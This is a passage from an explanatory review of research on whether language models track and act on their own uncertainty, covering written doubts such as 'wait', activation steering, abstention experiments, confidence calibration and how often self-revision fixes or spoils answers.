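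Kim and colleagues also offer a proof that occasional doubts are enough to bring the entropy to zero in the long run. The proof assumes that every doubt a model writes while it is still uncertain lowers the entropy by at least some fixed amount, but the "wait" in the table raises it. They could reply that the reduction comes from the check that follows the doubt, but then the proof would have to show that the check works. Zero entropy also means only that the model is certain of its answer, even if that answer is 308.

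A doubt that the model writes itself, such as "wait", brings no outside evidence either, unlike checking a sum on a calculator. It comes from the question, the text so far, the model's weights and some randomness in the choice of token. Kim and colleagues accept this, and they expect written doubts to matter less when a model can use tools or look things up. The doubt can help only by changing what the model does with the information it already has, for example by making it redo the sum. The inequality doesn't show that this will happen.

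### Can an unwritten doubt affect later text?

The third step of the argument is the weakest. The next token depends on the text so far, but the model also uses activations stored from earlier positions. If any layer below the top one registers an error at "308", later positions can use that information regardless of the words in between. So token-by-token generation does not imply that an unwritten doubt has no effect.

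The argument also makes it hard to explain how a doubt gets written. If an internal assessment leads the model to write "wait", that assessment has influenced the text before being written down. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*: even when a model writes out its reasoning, signals inside it must drive the decision to go back. Kim and colleagues could answer that an unwritten doubt can do nothing except prompt a written one.

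Experiments by Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a language model can do more. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, answered trivia questions and rated its confidence in each answer. A line break followed each answer and was the same whether the answer was right or wrong. Yet when the researchers replaced the model's activations at the line break with those from a less confident answer, its stated confidence fell. Activations from a more confident answer raised it.

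The answer was still visible, so the model might have worked out its confidence from scratch when it gave the rating. To test this, the researchers blocked the position that produces the rating from accessing activations at the line break. The rating changed in about 21% of trials, compared with about 10% when they blocked access to an irrelevant position. Blocking access to the question and the answer had no more effect than blocking access to the irrelevant position. The model had apparently stored an assessment before the request for a rating, and then used it.

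The same position can help a model detect its mistakes. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) prompted Gemma to judge whether its answers were correct. When they removed the information about the answer from the model's input, it could no longer do so. Restoring the original activations at only the line break, in a single layer, recovered about 74% of this ability. But erasing only those activations did not reduce the ability, because the last token of the answer carried much the same information.

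These answers were only a few words long. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied long chains of thought in three models with 32 billion parameters. They found a direction in the activations that separated high from low stated confidence. They then steered the activations along it at the end of sentences in which a model proposed an answer, without changing the text. Steering towards confidence lowered the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or similar by 22 to 34 percentage points, and steering towards doubt raised it by 36 to 42 points.

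Cheng and colleagues also tried changing the text. Adding a confident sentence after the proposed answer made the models stop reasoning sooner than steering did, but strong steering towards doubt did more to keep them reasoning than hedged sentences. Both the text and the activations can therefore control whether a model keeps checking. The researchers caution that steering shows what a signal can do, and that models may rely on it less without steering.

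Some models can also revise an answer without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) examines a small model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it answers. On 260 multiple-choice questions, the model settled on one answer and then switched to another in 32% of them. When asked what starfish are, for instance, it first favoured "fish" and then "echinoderm". About half of the switches ended at the correct answer. Ordinary models lack this loop, however, and may depend more on text. A switch also doesn't have to involve doubt, since the correct answer may just have taken longer to gain strength.

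A weaker claim than Kim and colleagues' could still be true. Writing down a doubt may make a model much more likely to check its work, even though an unwritten doubt can also have some effect.

### Adding and removing written doubts

Kim and colleagues have evidence for the weaker claim. They first used GPT-5 to classify the corrections models made to their own work in mathematics. Some corrections followed a visible problem, such as a negative length. In others, the model questioned its earlier work although nothing had obviously gone wrong. The second kind made up 22% to 35% of corrections in four reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. Models without this training corrected themselves fewer than 50 times in 4,800 solutions, almost always after a visible problem.

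These figures include only solutions where the correction led to the right answer. Kim and colleagues also checked how often doubts were justified. From each reasoning model, they took 80 solutions that contained a doubt without a visible error, and asked GPT-5 whether the reasoning had gone wrong before the doubt appeared. On average, it had in only 24% of cases, ranging from 16% to 37% between models.

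A figure of 24% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the models were wrong when they expressed no doubt. If their reasoning was off course 24% of the time overall, doubts scattered at random would have coincided with bad reasoning just as often. Kim and colleagues do not make this comparison, so their result doesn't show that the models expressed doubt more often when their reasoning was bad. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives some reason to suspect that expressed doubt is a poor guide. It compared six ways of estimating how uncertain a reasoning model is, and judging by the words of doubt in its chain of thought worked worst.

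In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues took failed solutions from two models that rarely express doubt. They cut each solution off 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of the way through and let the model continue, either directly or after a phrase such as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right." With a phrase, about 15% of the failed attempts reached the correct answer. Some recovered without one, since a model may by chance take a better path the second time. Solutions cut off near the end almost never recovered without a phrase, and the phrases made the most difference there.

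None of the phrases identified the mistake, so the result is good evidence that a bare expression of doubt can redirect a model. It is weaker evidence that the doubt itself mattered, because Kim and colleagues did not test a neutral phrase such as "Let me continue." Any interruption might have stopped the model from finishing its wrong answer. They also added doubts only to failed attempts, so the result does not show how much the same phrases would harm good ones.

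When Kim and colleagues prevented two reasoning models from writing nine words expressing doubt, including "wait" and "maybe", scores fell by around 10%. The models partly got round the ban by writing phrases like "hold on", so the researchers also retrained five models on 800 of their own correct solutions, written under an instruction not to express doubt. The best of the five then solved 13 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, down from 24. Training on 800 solutions full of doubts, with an average of 77 "waits" each, raised some models' scores by up to 2.6 times but lowered others.

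Solutions without doubts probably also contain fewer checks, so the retraining may have taught the models to stop checking as well as stop writing "wait". Kim and colleagues also compared the retrained models only with the originals. Retraining on 800 ordinary solutions would have shown how much of the damage came from the retraining itself.

They conclude that expressing uncertainty is a "linguistic habit" that models pick up quickly. This fits the results, but it fits less well with their view that written doubts reveal an internal assessment, because a model could learn to write "wait" at suitable intervals without assessing anything. In support of their view, models wrote more words of doubt on harder problems, and smaller models wrote more than larger ones. But solutions were also longer for harder problems and smaller models, and longer solutions would contain more of most words.

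### Confident mistakes and inserted doubts

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) separated monitoring from control more cleanly. Four models solved mathematics problems step by step. After each step, they wrote one percentage for how sure they were of that step and another for how sure they were of everything so far. Claude Opus 5.5, which could not see the percentages, then located the first mistake in 2,017 solutions. In a check on 100 flawed solutions with known mistakes, it had found the exact step in 85.

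When the models made their first mistake, their average confidence in their work so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%, about the same as in solutions without mistakes. Theron also measured how well confidence separated steps before the first mistake from later ones, comparing only steps at the same depth. The scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Simply predicting that later steps were more likely to be off course scored about 0.7. The models resembled Ben, who gave every quiz answer the same rating, but their ratings were also badly calibrated.

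Theron then cut the solutions off just after the first mistake, set both percentages to either 95% or 10%, and let the models continue. In a third condition, the original percentages stayed and the model continued after a sentence saying that the step seemed to contain an error. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the correct answer:

| Model | After 95% | After 10% | After being told of an error |
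|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 35.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 43.0% |

The low number raised the success rate by between 3.7 and 22.5 percentage points. The two versions differed only in the numbers, so interruption can't explain the gain, though it might in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Part of the apparent gain for Llama and Mistral may come from the harm done by the 95%, since they recovered in 13.4% and 6.6% of cases with their own percentages left in place.

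Doubt reduced accuracy when the models had made no mistake. Theron cut off correct solutions at similar depths and inserted the same confidence levels. Llama reached the correct answer in 81.8% of cases after a stated confidence of 95%, and in 68.8% after 10%. When an added instruction told it to re-examine earlier steps whenever confidence in the work so far was below 50%, the low number reduced Llama's accuracy by 22.8 percentage points.

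### How often a doubt has to be right

Whether doubts help overall depends on how often they fall on mistakes. Let p be the share of doubts that do, G the gain in success from doubting a wrong step, and C the loss from doubting a correct one. The average effect of a doubt is:

pG − (1 − p)C

This is positive when:

p > C / (G + C)

If C and G are equal, more than half of the doubts must be right. If a false alarm costs only a quarter of what a justified doubt gains, one in five is enough. Theron's results give these thresholds:

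| Model | Told to re-examine? | G (points) | C (points) | Share of doubts that must be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 6.3 | 3.5 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 15.0 | 5.8 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 10.2 | 13.0 | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 15.9 | 22.8 | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | No | 3.7 | 7.6 | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 2.5 | 11.0 | 81% |
| Phi-4 | No | 22.5 | 18.1 | 45% |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 35.0 | 9.1 | 21% |

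The figure of 21% for Phi-4 is uncertain, because it rests on only 18 correct solutions and the loss was not statistically significant.

About 24% of the doubts that Kim and colleagues studied fell on actual mistakes. At that rate, only Phi-4 with the instruction to re-examine would gain more correct answers than it lost. For every 100 doubts, Llama with the same instruction would gain about four correct answers from the 24 doubts that fell on mistakes and lose about 17 from the other 76.

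But those doubts came from reasoning models, and Theron tested no reasoning models. If doubts are right 24% of the time, a model benefits overall when a false alarm does less than about a third as much harm as a justified doubt does good. Cheng and colleagues found that reasoning models usually return to the same answer after checking it, so they may well meet this condition. A false alarm would then mainly waste time. This could explain why imprecise doubts improve reasoning models' results but harm models without the same training.

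The formula also treats each doubt separately, but a model that can doubt any step has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it wrongly doubts 5% of its correct steps and makes its first mistake at step six. The chance that it gets through the first five steps without a false alarm is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Theron counts the other 23% of attempts as failures, which is too pessimistic, because most models in the experiment usually still reached the right answer after a false alarm.

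### Control without monitoring

Whether Theron's models went back over their work depended on the number, and hardly at all on whether they had made a mistake. With the instruction to re-examine, Llama showed signs of going back in 92.3% of continuations when the 10% followed a mistake and 91.7% when it followed a correct step. For Phi-4, the figure was 83.5% in both cases.

In Nelson and Narens's terms, this was control without monitoring by the model up to that point. Claude Opus 5.5 had found the mistake, and Theron had supplied the doubt. The models may have started to monitor their work afterwards, because some found and repaired the error. They could also have redone that part of the problem and got a better result by chance.

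A model that has learned to write "wait" every few lines could catch mistakes it had not suspected, just as an accountant who checks every total does. Better results after written doubts are therefore poor evidence that a model doubted anything before it wrote them.

Theron's models may still have had some sense of their mistakes, even though their confidence percentages stayed flat. People can have a useful feeling of doubt and still be bad at turning it into a number, and Theron suggests that a model might likewise register an error internally without lowering its stated confidence. Theron did not test this. Doing so would have required measuring something other than what the models wrote.

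## Whether language models track their own certainty without writing it down

Theron's models kept reporting high confidence after making a mistake, but their activations may still have carried a useful signal of doubt. Animals in opt-out tasks show doubt by declining a test, and researchers have given language models a similar choice.

### Declining to answer with a single number

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested GPT-4o and three other models on 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. The experiment had four phases:

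1. The models had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded the probability that each model gave to its choice, rescaled to match more closely how often the model was right. In a separate run, they showed the model its answer and asked how likely it was to be correct, on a scale of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to decline.
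3. The researchers altered the activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B, to make it more or less confident.
4. They told the models to decline whenever their confidence fell below a given level, and varied that level from 0% to 100%.

The models had to reply with a single number, so they could not write down any doubts before deciding. DeepSeek tended to write more than the number, so the other three models provide cleaner evidence. The researchers measured confidence before giving the models the option to decline, so that option could not have affected the measurement.

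GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions in the second phase. It got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% of all questions when it had to answer. This modest gain shows that GPT-4o was not declining at random.

To find out what GPT-4o's choices depended on, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a formula to them. In its simplest version, where confidence runs from 0 to 1, it is:

P(decline) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(2.75 − 4.87 × confidence)))

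A simple model based on GPT-4o's confidence gives a 69% chance that it declines to answer when confidence is 0.4, and a 24% chance when it is 0.8. In this model, GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 0.56 (2.75 / 4.87). The reported figure is about 0.77, from a version that also includes the question's difficulty, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

Confidence predicted whether GPT-4o declined to answer about ten times as strongly as any of three rival factors: how often it got the question right over 20 runs, how closely text found on Wikipedia matched the question, and the question's topic and wording. But the measure of topic and wording captured only 23% of the variation between questions, so GPT-4o may still have learned to avoid certain kinds of question.

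### Making a model more or less willing to answer

In the third phase, the researchers compared Gemma's average activations on 25 questions where it strongly preferred answering to declining with those on 25 where this preference was weaker. They added or subtracted the difference while Gemma worked on 500 new questions. Gemma declined 66.5% of the questions when they steered it strongly towards low confidence, 7.0% when they steered it towards high confidence, and about 28% without steering.

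The researchers estimated that 67% of this effect came from a shift in confidence and 26% from a change in how readily Gemma declined at a given level of confidence. The calculation can't establish the sequence these figures suggest, in which steering raises Gemma's confidence, which then leads it to answer. They measured the shift in confidence as the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of declining. Gemma picks whichever option has the highest probability, so this measure is almost the same as the decision it is supposed to explain.

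They also used the gap between those two probabilities to choose the questions for the steering direction, so the direction might represent willingness to answer rather than certainty about the answer. A direction taken from the first phase, when Gemma could not decline, would have been more convincing. The experiment is good evidence that an unwritten internal state controls whether Gemma declines, but weaker evidence that this state tracks how likely Gemma is to be right.

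In the fourth phase, the models declined more often when the researchers set a higher threshold. GPT-4o's choices depended about equally on the threshold and on the confidence it had shown in the first phase. But it followed the instruction only loosely. According to the fitted formula, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when:

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

GPT-4o declined to answer half the time even when it was 80% confident and had been told to answer if it was more than about 46% confident.

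Gemma hardly ever declined under the original instructions, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used one that made it decline every question at a threshold of 100%. They also excluded a fifth model, Llama 70B, because it had declined only 4% of the questions in the second phase. The results therefore show only that some models can use their confidence to decide when to decline, given suitable instructions. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) gives some independent support. In its game, models could delegate questions, and most models' choices reflected their earlier uncertainty, even after controlling for superficial features of the questions.

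### Why stated confidence also predicted declining

The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Its discrimination scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for confidence taken from their probabilities. But for all four models, stated confidence helped predict which questions they would decline, even after accounting for those probabilities.

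A model's confidence can predict whether it will answer a question without predicting whether the answer is right. Nelson and Narens's students stopped studying when they felt they had learned the material, although that feeling was badly wrong. Similarly, a model may report low confidence and decline to answer a question about an obscure prize because the topic is obscure, even when it has the right answer.

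Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models have two partly separate signals, one tied to choosing an answer and the other to evaluating it. However, two imperfect measures of a single signal could give the same result. Suppose someone turns on the heating when a room feels cold, and the room has two imprecise thermometers. Each reading would help predict what she does even if we knew the other, because each thermometer has its own errors, although both measure the same temperature.

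Gemma's activations just before it answers offer some support for two signals. They accounted for 39% of the variation in its stated confidence and 58% of the variation in its probabilities. They also accounted for much of the variation in each measure that the other did not explain, so the differences between the two measures are not just random error. But the activations also predicted whether Gemma would decline to answer, and did so better than the two measures combined. The researchers could not identify why, so something besides confidence may be involved.

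### When a model forms its confidence

When a model declines to answer, its uncertainty affects the next token. Kim and colleagues could accept this, because they claim only that a doubt the model hasn't written down cannot affect later text. Experiments on how models produce a confidence rating test that claim better.

Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's activations at the line break after its answer contain an assessment of that answer. Activations can depend only on earlier text, so Gemma must compute this assessment before it processes the request for a rating.

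The assessment also seems to contain more information than the probabilities of the answer's words. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. This comparison is not decisive, because thousands of activations can be expected to predict more than six numbers. But the researchers also found that steering the activations just before the answer, which determine its first word, did not change Gemma's later rating, while steering at the line break did. This suggests that the rating depends mainly on an evaluation of the finished answer.

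In the abstention experiment, by contrast, the activations already reflected stated confidence before Gemma answered, probably because the prompt listed the possible answers and Gemma could evaluate them before choosing one. The activations did not yet reflect stated confidence at the end of the question, before the options appeared.

Most of these experiments prevented the models from reasoning in writing. When Kumaran and colleagues repeated some of them on Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, they again found a confidence signal just after the final answer, but erasing it there had little effect because activations throughout the chain of thought also carried information about confidence. Long written reasoning may therefore give a model more places to store its confidence, even if none of the words express doubt.

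### Monitoring or just weak evidence?

A language model could decline a question without assessing its own thinking. Declining was option 5 in a list, and the language model might choose it only because none of the other four had much support, as in the simple model of the rat experiments.

Evidence that a model can reject an answer it has just given is harder to explain this way. Kumaran and colleagues argue that if one signal both selects the answer and determines confidence, the model can never conclude that it was wrong, because the signal is always strongest for the answer it chose. This overstates the case, because the strongest signal can still be weak. If four answers have probabilities of 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%, the first is the best choice but is still more likely to be wrong than right.

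Their results are more persuasive than this argument. They showed Gemma its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it caught about a third of its mistakes. The researchers then looked only at the wrong answers, and asked what distinguished the mistakes that Gemma caught from those it missed:

| Measure | How well it separated caught from missed mistakes |
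|---|---|
| Probability of the words in the answer | 0.48 |
| Stated confidence | 0.74 |
| Activations at the line break after the answer | 0.96 |

The probabilities were no better than chance, so Gemma was not simply rejecting the answers it had assigned the lowest probability. On a second attempt, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. It always gave its most probable answer, so the improvement was not due to luck.

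Kumaran and colleagues compare this to the difference between recall and recognition. Someone trying to name the capital of Australia may say Sydney, then recognise that it is wrong. Similarly, a model may use one process to produce an answer and another to check how well it fits the question.

But the check need not be about the model itself. Gemma also detected wrong answers that researchers supplied, and it detected them better than its own mistakes, partly because some of the supplied answers were implausible. It may have a general ability to judge whether an answer fits a question, and may apply it to its own answers as it would to anyone's. This would meet the lenient definition of metacognition but not the strict one, because the judgement that Sydney is not the capital of Australia is not about the model's own state.

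*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that a model could produce the same report with or without representing its own state. Researchers therefore need experiments that would turn out differently in the two cases. They could, for example, make Gemma's recall less reliable while leaving the question and answer unchanged. If its confidence in its own answers then fell but its confidence in other people's answers did not, it would be responding to something about its own processing.

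### Probabilities compared with words

Several studies from 2026 measured how well different kinds of confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. The most useful comparisons took both measures from the same model on the same questions:

| Model | Study | From probabilities | Stated in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Kumaran and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 80B | Kumaran and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.60 |
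| DeepSeek 671B | Kumaran and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Kumaran and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Distillation study | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The last row comes from *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026). Gemma 3 4B reported nearly maximum confidence in 98% of its answers, although only 57% were right. Classifiers trained on its activations scored between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the layer and position. So the activations contained much more information about the model's accuracy than its confidence ratings did.

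Answer probabilities scored even higher, between 0.76 and 0.85, in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), which tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on free-response trivia questions. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the table, because the questions were different and the models did not also rate their confidence in words.

Stated confidence is not always this poor. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) measured the stated confidence of 33 models on exam questions in many subjects. Scores ranged from 0.50 for the smallest Gemma model to 0.81 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Google's Gemma models had the lowest average of any family, 0.57, compared with 0.78 for Anthropic's models. Much of the research on activations uses Gemma, so it may overstate how much information models in general leave unstated.

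Newer models can also score higher without monitoring themselves better. The score rose from 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.77 for Gemma 4 31B, mainly because the newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions the older one had confidently got wrong. It was about as confident as the older model in the remaining mistakes. By contrast, average confidence in the remaining mistakes fell from 89% to 81% between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, which looks like better monitoring.

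A model can do well on one measure of monitoring and badly on another. Twenty of the 33 models had also taken a test in which they could keep or withdraw each answer. Their scores on that test were unrelated to how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The two tests used different questions, but the result is a reason not to judge a model's monitoring by its confidence ratings alone.

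The wording of the request also matters. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to rate several aspects of their own performance on 38 tasks. Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than ratings of confidence. Effort ratings were most useful for reasoning tasks, perhaps because the models had just written long solutions and could judge the effort from the text. If so, the ratings would be closer to Carruthers's idea of self-interpretation than to reading out an internal signal.

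Training can bring a model's stated confidence closer to what its activations contain. Cacioli had Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 questions ten times, then trained it to state higher confidence on questions it had answered correctly more often. Its score rose from 0.55 to 0.77, while training on the same confidence levels in shuffled order gave a score of 0.50. An earlier version of the training failed because it left out the questions Gemma usually got wrong, so almost every example had high confidence.

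In the successful version, Gemma gave its confidence as either 5% or 95% almost every time, and its accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points. It may also have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong instead of assessing each answer. But the result shows that a model can state its confidence badly even when it has the information to do better.

### An internal direction for reflection

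At many points in a solution, a reasoning model can either continue or check its work. In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for an internal state behind these choices in three reasoning models. They divided each chain of thought into steps and classified a step as reflective if it contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me check". They then compared average activations at the start of reflective steps with those at the start of other steps.

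This gave them a direction they could use to control how much the models wrote. Pushing the activations against it at the start of each step made the models write less, and pushing along it made them write more. With the strongest push against it, a model with 14 billion parameters used 43% fewer tokens on school mathematics problems, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 95%. On harder problems it used 32% fewer tokens but lost 2.2 percentage points of accuracy.

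Activations along the same direction also predicted whether the final answer was right, with scores of 0.77, 0.56 and 0.85 for the three models. Yan and colleagues conclude that the direction encodes uncertainty, and that uncertainty triggers reflection. But they measured these activations after the model had finished reasoning, so the direction might record only how much the model had reflected. That would also predict mistakes, even if the model had never assessed its reasoning, because models reflect more on hard problems and get more of them wrong.

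Yan and colleagues also measured uncertainty just before the models reflected. In one model, the average next-token entropy was 0.73 in steps before a reflective step and 0.60 in other steps. The difference is consistent with uncertainty leading to reflection, but it is modest, and entropy can be high for other reasons. For example, "so" and "therefore" may be about equally likely as the next word even when the conclusion is not uncertain.

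The direction may also partly represent the word "Wait", since reflective steps often begin with it. If researchers stopped a model from writing such words and the direction still made it recheck its calculations, that would be better evidence that the direction controls the checking and not only the wording.

### Reasoning without text

Some experimental models do part of their reasoning without producing words. An ordinary model reduces the result of its top layer to a single token. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that this discards everything else the result represented, such as other plausible next steps. In a system called Coconut, the model instead feeds the result back in as the next input, repeating this several times before it answers in words. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes a related system, CODI, which learns to compress written reasoning into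 the same kind of wordless steps.

These models are a useful test because they can't rely on written doubts. According to *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), this kind of reasoning can beat written chains of thought on tasks that benefit from backtracking or exploring several paths. This suggests that a model can give up one path for another without writing "wait". However, it could also keep several paths open at once and choose the best one, in which case it would not need to detect that a path had failed.

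*Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) looked for signs of correctness in wordless reasoning. The researchers collected five attempts at each problem from a model that reasons in up to 32 steps, and trained a classifier to predict from the model's activations whether each answer would be right. After a few steps, the classifier could easily tell correct attempts from incorrect ones, but this does not show that the model used the difference to correct itself.

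It is also unclear how much the wordless steps contribute to the model's answer. *The Weight of Silence* argues from a study of chess that the model's weights matter more, and questions the common assumption that the steps serve as a scratchpad. If the model can solve a problem about as well without those steps, a signal found in them may have little to do with how it reached the answer.

### From declining a question to redirecting an argument

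The abstention experiments are the strongest evidence that models act on confidence they have not written down, but the experiments used questions that the models could answer in one step. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the same process operates during long reasoning. A model can decline a question with only a general sense that it may be wrong, but to repair a long argument it has to find the faulty step, go back to it and try something else.

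High confidence in one step can also be misleading about the whole argument. Suppose a model has calculated 17 times 24 as 308 instead of 408 and now has to divide the result by 4. It gets 77, and high confidence in that step would be justified because the division is correct. To recognize that 77 is wrong, the model would need to still doubt 308 or have some reason to check the earlier calculation.

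*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* describes research in which a model's activations indicated, before it had finished writing out its reasoning, whether an intermediate answer was correct. The researchers could therefore stop the model early with little loss of accuracy. Deciding when to stop is a form of control, but it is easier than deciding which earlier step to return to.

A stronger test would give the model solutions that contain a known mistake and prevent it from expressing doubt in writing. If the model still returned to the faulty step, and did so less often when researchers erased an internal error signal, then unwritten doubt would have redirected its reasoning. Even this would not show that the model could do without text altogether, because it would still be writing out its calculations.

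## How often reflective passages correct a model's errors

Reflection makes a model more accurate only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. Researchers have measured this either by asking a model to review a finished answer or by searching long chains of thought for places where the model revised an earlier conclusion.

In 2023, two methods made self-correction look promising. In Self-Refine, a model criticised its own answer and wrote a new one. In Reflexion, it wrote notes on its attempts and used them when it tried again. But Reflexion also gave the model outside information, such as whether its code had passed a test, as Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*. Jie Huang and colleagues reported later in 2023 that without such help, models rarely fixed their reasoning and often made it worse. According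 to Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Huang's group suspected that some earlier successes came from using outside feedback to decide when to stop. Stopping as soon as an answer is right prevents the model from replacing it with a wrong one.

Yang removed that help in an experiment with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The model wrote four answers to each question, criticised each one and then gave a final answer. On questions that required combining several facts, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.2%. When the model saw its four answers without the criticisms, it scored 80.8%, so the criticisms seem to have caused the drop. They tended to raise accuracy when most of the four answers were wrong and lower it when most were right.

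Interest revived in 2025 with R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its developers highlighted what became known as an "aha moment", in which the model wrote "Wait" partway through a solution, then rechecked its steps and changed its approach without being asked to. But one striking example isn't evidence of how often such passages help.

### Errors fixed and right answers spoiled

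Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 models to answer questions and then reconsider, with no new information. If a is the share of first answers that are right, R the share of wrong answers that the model fixes and H the share of right answers that it spoils, the change in accuracy is:

net gain = (1 − a)R − aH

Two of Zhang's results show why the first term matters so much:

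| | Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 230 of 1,319 (17.4%) | 2,921 of 3,270 (89.3%) |
| Wrong answers fixed | 381 of 1,089 (35.0%) | 122 of 349 (35.0%) |
| Right answers spoiled | 44 of 230 (19.1%) | 159 of 2,921 (5.4%) |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models fixed 35% of their mistakes, and the larger one was much less likely to spoil a right answer. But it had so few mistakes to fix that reviewing its answers did more harm than good. Rearranging the formula shows that a review helps only when:

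a < R / (R + H)

For the larger model, this limit is about 86.5%, and the model was already right 89.3% of the time. This is the same rule as for Theron's inserted doubts, applied to a model that expresses doubt about every answer it gives.

The smaller model's gain may be less impressive than it looks, because a score of 17.4% on school mathematics is very low for a model of this kind, and Zhang marked answers wrong if the scoring software could not read them. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) found that in small and medium-sized models, revision made only a small difference on problems where the software could read both the original and revised answers. Nearly all the variation in whether revision helped or hurt came from answers becoming readable or unreadable.

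Always accepting the second answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Zhang tried five wordings of the request for a second answer on the yes/no questions, and all lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it least, while pressing models to change their answers made more correct answers wrong than it fixed.

A model could avoid much of this harm if it reviewed only the answers that needed it. Zhang trained separate software to choose which answers to review, based on features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, reviewing every answer lowered accuracy on the yes/no questions from 80.8% to 72.3%, but selective review raised it to 86.0%. The approach failed for another model, which would have improved from 56.1% to 83.7% by reviewing every answer but gained nothing from selective review. Zhang treats these results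 as exploratory.

The mistakes that stronger models still make may also be harder for them to fix. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a study by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their errors than stronger ones did. But Zhang's results don't always follow this pattern. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that initially solved 79.5% of the school mathematics problems fixed 48% of its mistakes, a larger share than the much weaker Llama model did.

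### What models do after their first answer

Reasoning models often review their work without being asked. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model to mark every line that stated a possible final answer, and treated everything after the first such line as reflection. When people checked 100 solutions, they agreed with 94% of the marks.

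Over 90% of the reflections confirmed the answer the model already had. In most cases, fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Depending on the model, reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These figures make reflection look almost useless, but they are partly low because many first answers were right. Confirming a right answer is what a good checker should do. The share of wrong first answers that the model eventually fixed would be a fairer measure. It is possible to estimate this for Qwen3-8B, because Kang and colleagues also tested what happened when they stopped it at its first answer:

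| Problem set | Accuracy when stopped | Accuracy when allowed to finish | Mistakes removed | Tokens saved by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% | 23% |
| Olympiad Bench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 14% | 28% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 19% | 29% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% | 37% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% | 49% |

The fourth column shows the gain in accuracy divided by the share of problems the model got wrong when stopped. On average, letting the model continue removed about a fifth of its mistakes. This may be an overestimate, since the software that detected first answers sometimes stopped the model too early.

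Kang and colleagues found that models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones, and they conclude that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty. Yet Qwen3-8B removed the largest share of its mistakes on MATH-500, the easiest set, though the gain was only about 15 problems. Plausibly, a model may catch a slip in a problem it knows how to solve but fail to fix a solution that was wrong from the start.

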